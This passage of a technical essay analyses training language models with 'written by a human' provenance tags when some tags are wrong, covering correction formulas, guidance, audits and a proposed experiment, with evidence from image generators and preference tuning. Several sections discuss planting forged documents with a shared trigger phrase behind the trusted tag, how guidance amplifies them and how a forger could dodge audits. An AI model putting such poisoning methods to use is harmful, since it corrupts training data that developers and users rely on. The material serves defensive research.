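The large set gave better images overall, presumably because it had 20 times as many photographs. A developer who withholds tags doesn't lose training data in this way, since the model still learns to write from the untagged documents. But Kaneko and colleagues' large set had far more errors than most tags would, and there is much less to gain from withholding a tag that is wrong 1% of the time.

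Withholding uncertain tags also changes what the tag means, because it stays only on the documents the detector classifies with the most confidence. If the detector has low confidence on formal prose, most human-written proofs will lose their tags, and the model will have few tagged examples to draw on when a user asks for a human proof. A developer could instead tag only pages archived before capable chatbots existed. Almost none of those tags would be wrong, but the model might learn that "written by a human" indicates older text.

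### Correcting for known error rates

Instead of removing wrong tags, a developer can estimate how common they are and subtract their effect. Suppose a corpus has two tags, H for human text and U for chatbot text. A fraction a of the documents tagged H are really by chatbots, and a fraction b of those tagged U are really by people. Let p(x|H) and p(x|U) be the true distributions of human and chatbot documents, and p̃(x|H) and p̃(x|U) the distributions that the model learns behind the two tags. If the errors are random, the mixture formula gives

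p̃(x|H) = (1 − a)·p(x|H) + a·p(x|U)

p̃(x|U) = b·p(x|H) + (1 − b)·p(x|U)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − b and the second by a, then subtracting, eliminates p(x|U):

p(x|H) = [(1 − b)·p̃(x|H) − a·p̃(x|U)] / (1 − a − b)

For example, 2% of human documents and 30% of chatbot documents end with a list of takeaways. If 10% of the documents under each tag are mistagged, the model will write such a list 4.8% of the time after the H tag and 27.2% of the time after the U tag. The formula gives (0.9 × 4.8% − 0.1 × 27.2%) / 0.8 = 2%, the true rate for human documents.

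The correction fails when a + b is 1, because both tags are then followed by the same mixture of documents. If a is 10% and b is 90%, for instance, nine tenths of the documents are human-written after either tag, so comparing the tags provides no information. As a + b approaches 1, the division increasingly magnifies any inaccuracy in what the model has learned, by a factor of up to (1 − b + a)/(1 − a − b). This factor is 1.25 when both error rates are 10%, 5 at 40%, and 50 at 49%. Thekumparampil and colleagues proved a bound for image generators that grows in the same way, and showed that no tighter bound holds in general.

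Even with low error rates, the correction can fail for particular prompts. To apply it to a language model, a developer would run the model once with each tag and track the ratio r between the probabilities that the U run and the H run have given to the text so far. The corrected probability of the next token is

[(1 − b)·p̃(next|H) − a·r·p̃(next|U)] / [(1 − b) − a·r]

If U is never wrong, a·r equals the local wrong share. When a prompt asks for a kind of proof that AI systems wrote 91% of the time, the denominator is only 0.09. An error of 10% in the model's estimate for U could then double the result or reduce it almost to zero, so the correction is least reliable for the prompts that most need it.

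The subtraction also assumes that the wrongly tagged documents are a random sample of chatbot text. Suppose that 1% of the documents tagged H are wrongly tagged and that all of these are mathematics, while only 2% of chatbot text is mathematics. Subtracting 1% of general chatbot text then removes only about a fiftieth of the wrongly tagged mathematics. It also subtracts recipes and travel guides, even though none were wrongly tagged. The developer could estimate a and b separately for each subject, but would need enough checked documents on each one.

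The correction doesn't remove forgeries that contain a trigger phrase. The phrase appears only after H, so subtracting the text that follows U leaves it in place. When a and b are both 10%, the correction raises the probability of these forgeries by a factor of 1.125.

### Evidence from image generators

Researchers have had more success building the errors into training than subtracting them afterwards. Thekumparampil and colleagues and Kaneko and colleagues did this in 2018 for generators trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The training program replaces the labels of generated images with wrong ones at the known error rate before passing them to the discriminator. If a tenth of the real dog images are labelled "cat", the program also labels a tenth of the generated dog images "cat". The generator can then match the real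 data only by producing images of the requested class.

With half of the labels wrong, Thekumparampil and colleagues' corrected generator drew the requested handwritten digit 99.4% of the time. They also tried a loss that inverts the error rates, as the subtraction formula does, but on CIFAR-10 photographs with many wrong labels, training was very unstable and the generator produced garbage. Labels that are usually wrong are still informative if the developer knows they are usually wrong. Kaneko and colleagues tested this by swapping 70% of the cat and dog labels. When asked for cats, one ordinary generator drew 13% cats and 84% dogs, while the corrected version drew 85% cats and 10% dogs.

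Na and colleagues adapted the idea to diffusion models in 2024, with a correction that depends on the half-finished image. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (Chen, Dobbie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't rely on known error rates. The method gives every training image a blank label, then gradually fills in a substitute based on the model's own predictions. It stops updating the substitutes early because networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorize individual errors.

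The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with random label errors. The scores are class-wise FID (lower is better), which is calculated separately for each class, so generating images of the wrong class worsens the score.

| Wrong labels | No correction | Na and colleagues (2024) | Chen and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | – | – |
| 20% | 16.2 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 40% | 30.5 | 15.9 | 10.6 |
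| 60% | 51.7 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| 80% | 79.4 | 79.0 | 68.4 |

At a 40% error rate, the 2024 correction removed about 70% of the damage, and the 2025 method removed nearly all of it. Without any correction, the ordinary FID rose only from 1.92 to 2.07, so it would not have revealed the problem.

Both methods did worse on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. With 40% errors there, Na and colleagues' correction removed only about a fifth of the damage. Chen and colleagues report that training with that correction often collapsed at error rates above 60%. Their own method needed an additional step that blurs its substitute labels. Without that step, it scored worse than no correction, 37.1 against 30.5. Rare tags would probably be harder to correct than common ones, because they too have fewer examples.

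Developers seldom know error rates in advance, but they can sometimes estimate them from the faulty labels. On CIFAR-10, Na and colleagues got almost the same class-wise FID with estimated rates (15.8) as with the true ones (15.9). But on CIFAR-100 with 70% random errors, the class accuracy of Kaneko and colleagues' generators was only 1% with estimated rates, no better than chance. Estimating the rates from a small set of checked labels may be safer. For the clothing photographs, Kaneko and colleagues used 25,000 images that had both checked and unchecked labels. Their best class accuracy, 57.0%, came from combining the correction with the checked and unchecked images. Training on the checked images alone gave 56.6%, so the million extra photographs added little to class accuracy, although they did improve the quality of the generated images.

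### Corrections in language models

No published language model appears to have used such a correction for tags, but researchers have corrected other kinds of label. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) treats a model's next-token predictions as noisy labels and corrects them with a table of error probabilities. This method corrects errors in the tokens themselves, not in a tag that comes before them.

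The most similar correction is used in fine-tuning on preferences, where each training example has two answers and a label for the better one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same chance ε of being flipped. They weight the ordinary loss by 1 − ε, subtract ε times the loss with the answers reversed, and divide by 1 − 2ε. This is the tag formula with both error rates equal to ε. They also prove a bound on the model's error, which likewise grows as 1/(1 − 2ε). In tests on film reviews and on conversations about helpfulness and harm, training with the correction was more robust to flipped labels than ordinary training.

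A single error rate doesn't show which labels are wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each comparison its own weight. The weight falls when the model's prediction strongly conflicts with the label, and it can fall far enough to reverse the label. The model's win rate did not decline as they increased the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30%.

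Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. If the true odds between two answers are e^d to 1, and flipped and correct labels are equally common, any method that judges from a single label whether it was flipped will be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^|d|) of the time. That is 50% when the answers are equally good and 1% when d is 4.6. Similarly, a wrong tag is easy to detect on a long document in obvious chatbot prose, but it can't be detected from the text if people and chatbots are equally likely to have written it.

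For tags, the equivalent of the 2018 method would be to train on the loss

−log[(1 − a)·p(x|H) + a·p(x|U)]

for each document tagged H, and the corresponding loss for each document tagged U. The model would read every document twice, once with each tag, and attribute it mainly to whichever fits better. Unlike subtraction, this can never produce a negative probability. It would roughly double the cost of training, and it would treat a forgery as genuine if nothing similar appeared behind U.

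### Strengthening the tag with guidance

Guidance needs no estimate of the error rates. The model makes one prediction with the tag and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor γ. Applied to a whole document, the standard formula is

p(x) · [p(x|tag) / p(x)]^γ

By Bayes' rule, p(x|tag)/p(x) equals P(tag|x)/P(tag), and P(tag) is the same for every document. Guided samples therefore follow a distribution proportional to

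p(x) · P(tag|x)^γ

where P(tag|x) is the chance that a document like x carries the tag. At γ = 1, this is ordinary sampling with the tag.

Suppose that half of the corpus is human-written and that 10% of the tags are flipped at random. A human document then has the human tag with probability 0.9 and a chatbot document with probability 0.1. The fraction of wrong output is

0.1^γ / (0.9^γ + 0.1^γ)

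This is 10% at γ = 1 and 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%, at γ = 2. The next table adds two harder cases. In the first, 1% of the corpus should have the tag, and 1% of the tags in each group are flipped. In the second, AI systems wrote a quarter of the corpus, the tag's wrong share is 1%, and the prompt is for a proof that is 1,000 times as common in AI text as in other text.

| γ | Equal groups, 10% flips | Narrow tag, 1% flips | Prompt for a proof |
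|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 3.6% | 9% | 64% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

Guidance can make a tag useful even when half the documents carrying it are mislabeled, as long as the errors are random. Its effect depends on how much more often human documents get the tag than chatbot documents do. If 1% of tags are flipped, that ratio is 99 to 1, and each increase of 1 in the guidance strength γ divides the odds of generating a wrong document by 99.

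Guidance does not reduce distinctive forgeries. If forgeries contain a particular phrase that appears only after the trusted tag, P(tag|x) is 1 for them, higher than the 0.9 for genuine human documents. With equal groups and 10% flips, raising γ from 1 to 2 makes these forgeries 22% more common in the output. Guidance also will not reduce chatbot-written proofs if a detector systematically gives them all the human tag.

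Withholding tags makes this worse. If the developer withholds the tag from half of the genuine human documents but from none of the forgeries, P(tag|x) is 0.5 for the genuine documents and 1 for the forgeries. Raising γ from 1 to 2 then doubles the forgeries' share of the output, and raising it from 1 to 3 quadruples it.

A developer who uses both remedies also has to choose carefully which documents to leave untagged. Guidance requires an estimate of p(x) for the whole corpus, but if only the doubtful documents are untagged, the model will learn the distribution of doubtful documents instead. One solution is to mark doubtful documents "author uncertain" and leave the tag off a random sample of all documents.

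Programs apply guidance to each token, which only approximates the formula for whole documents. Suppose that an opening word appears in 75% of human documents and 25% of chatbot documents, and that the second word always shows whether a human or a chatbot wrote the document. With equal groups, 10% of tags flipped and γ = 2, the exact formula gives 1.2% wrong documents and uses the opening word 74% of the time. Token-by-token guidance gives 0.9% wrong documents but uses the opening word 84% of the time. It exaggerates early signs of human writing because it adjusts each word without accounting for how the document could continue.

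Over hundreds of tokens, such exaggerations could add up to text that caricatures the tag. *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, which mostly used γ = 1.5, warns that guided predictions are no longer faithful probabilities. Na and colleagues found that wrong labels also harm guidance in image generation. With 40% of the labels wrong, combining guidance with their correction gave a better match to the requested class at the same image quality.

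### Auditing the tagged documents

An audit can show whether the other remedies are necessary. If a share ε of documents have wrong tags, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen documents are all tagged correctly is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when ε is 0.1%, so an audit of 3,000 documents that finds no wrong tags gives 95% confidence that ε is below about 0.1%.

The same audit says almost nothing about a few forgeries. If 250 of 10 million tagged documents are forged, the chance that a sample of 3,000 includes any of them is

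1 − (1 − 0.000025)³⁰⁰⁰ = 7%

Raising this to 95% would take about 120,000 documents. Both calculations also assume that the auditors recognize every wrongly tagged document they see. If they miss half, the first audit's upper bound on the share of wrongly tagged documents rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If they never recognize the chatbot prose, the audit can't provide an upper bound.

A developer can use an audit that finds errors to estimate the rates needed for a correction, though not very precisely. If 30 of 3,000 audited documents have the wrong tag, the estimated share of wrong tags is 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. To estimate b as well, the developer would have to audit documents with the other tag.

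Auditing the documents that resemble the requests users will make is usually more efficient. In the research proof example, someone who read all 110 proofs with the human tag would discover that AI systems wrote 100 of them. Similarly, when forgeries make up 71% of the documents on a subject, a random sample of five will include at least one forgery 99.8% of the time. However, it is hard to know which subject to check. A program could list rare phrases that occur in many tagged documents and nowhere else, but most would be harmless names and jargon, and a forger could keep a phrase off the list by also planting it in untagged text.

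### A direct test

Testing how much of this applies to language models would take fairly few resources. Kaneko and colleagues' image experiments are a useful template. They tested several generators on two datasets at five error rates from 10% to 90%, with errors either spread over all classes or confined to similar ones. A test on tags should use much lower error rates, because developers most need to know what happens when 1% or less of the tags are wrong.

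The experimenter needs text whose author is known for certain, such as web pages archived before 2020 and chatbot documents of similar length on the same subjects. Every run should use the same documents, with only the tags changed. Otherwise, a shortage of good text could look like an effect of wrong tags. One possible set of conditions follows.

| Feature | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Wrong share, random errors | 0, 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 50% |
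| Wrong share, errors on one subject | 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10%, on a subject that makes up a tenth of the tagged documents |
| Frequency of the trusted tag | Half of the corpus, or one document in 1,000 |
| Main model | 160 million parameters, 16 billion tokens, three random seeds |
| Larger models | 500 million and 1.6 billion parameters, for a few of the conditions |

That makes 66 runs of the main model. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each run would take about 15 GPU-hours, based on the main MeCo run. All 66 would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, less than that MeCo run. The larger models matter because they may learn rare errors that a small one does not learn.

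In separate training runs, researchers should plant 50, 250 or 1,000 forged documents that share a phrase. They should do each run twice, once with every other tag correct and once with 1% of the other tags wrong, to test whether a tag with frequent errors is easier to override. Comparing the tag "written by a human" with an arbitrary code would measure how much protection the tag's ordinary meaning gives.

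The main result should be the share of sampled documents of the wrong kind, rather than perplexity, which barely changes even when many tags are wrong. For each model, the experimenter could sample 10,000 documents at a temperature of 1, without excluding unlikely tokens. An ideal model with a wrong share of 1% would generate about 100 chatbot documents, with a standard deviation of 10, so a 30% departure from the mixture formula would be visible. At 0.1%, it would generate about ten. The classifier that counts them would therefore have to mislabel far fewer than one in 1,000 human documents as a chatbot's, and the experimenter should measure that rate on documents that were not in the model's training data.

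The experimenter should draw samples from several kinds of prompt: the tag alone, neutral openings, openings more typical of people or of chatbots, requests on the mislabelled subject, and the planted phrase. For each kind, the experimenter can compare the count with the odds formula's prediction. Repeating the sampling with γ at 1.5, 2 and 3 would then test guidance on the same models without further training.
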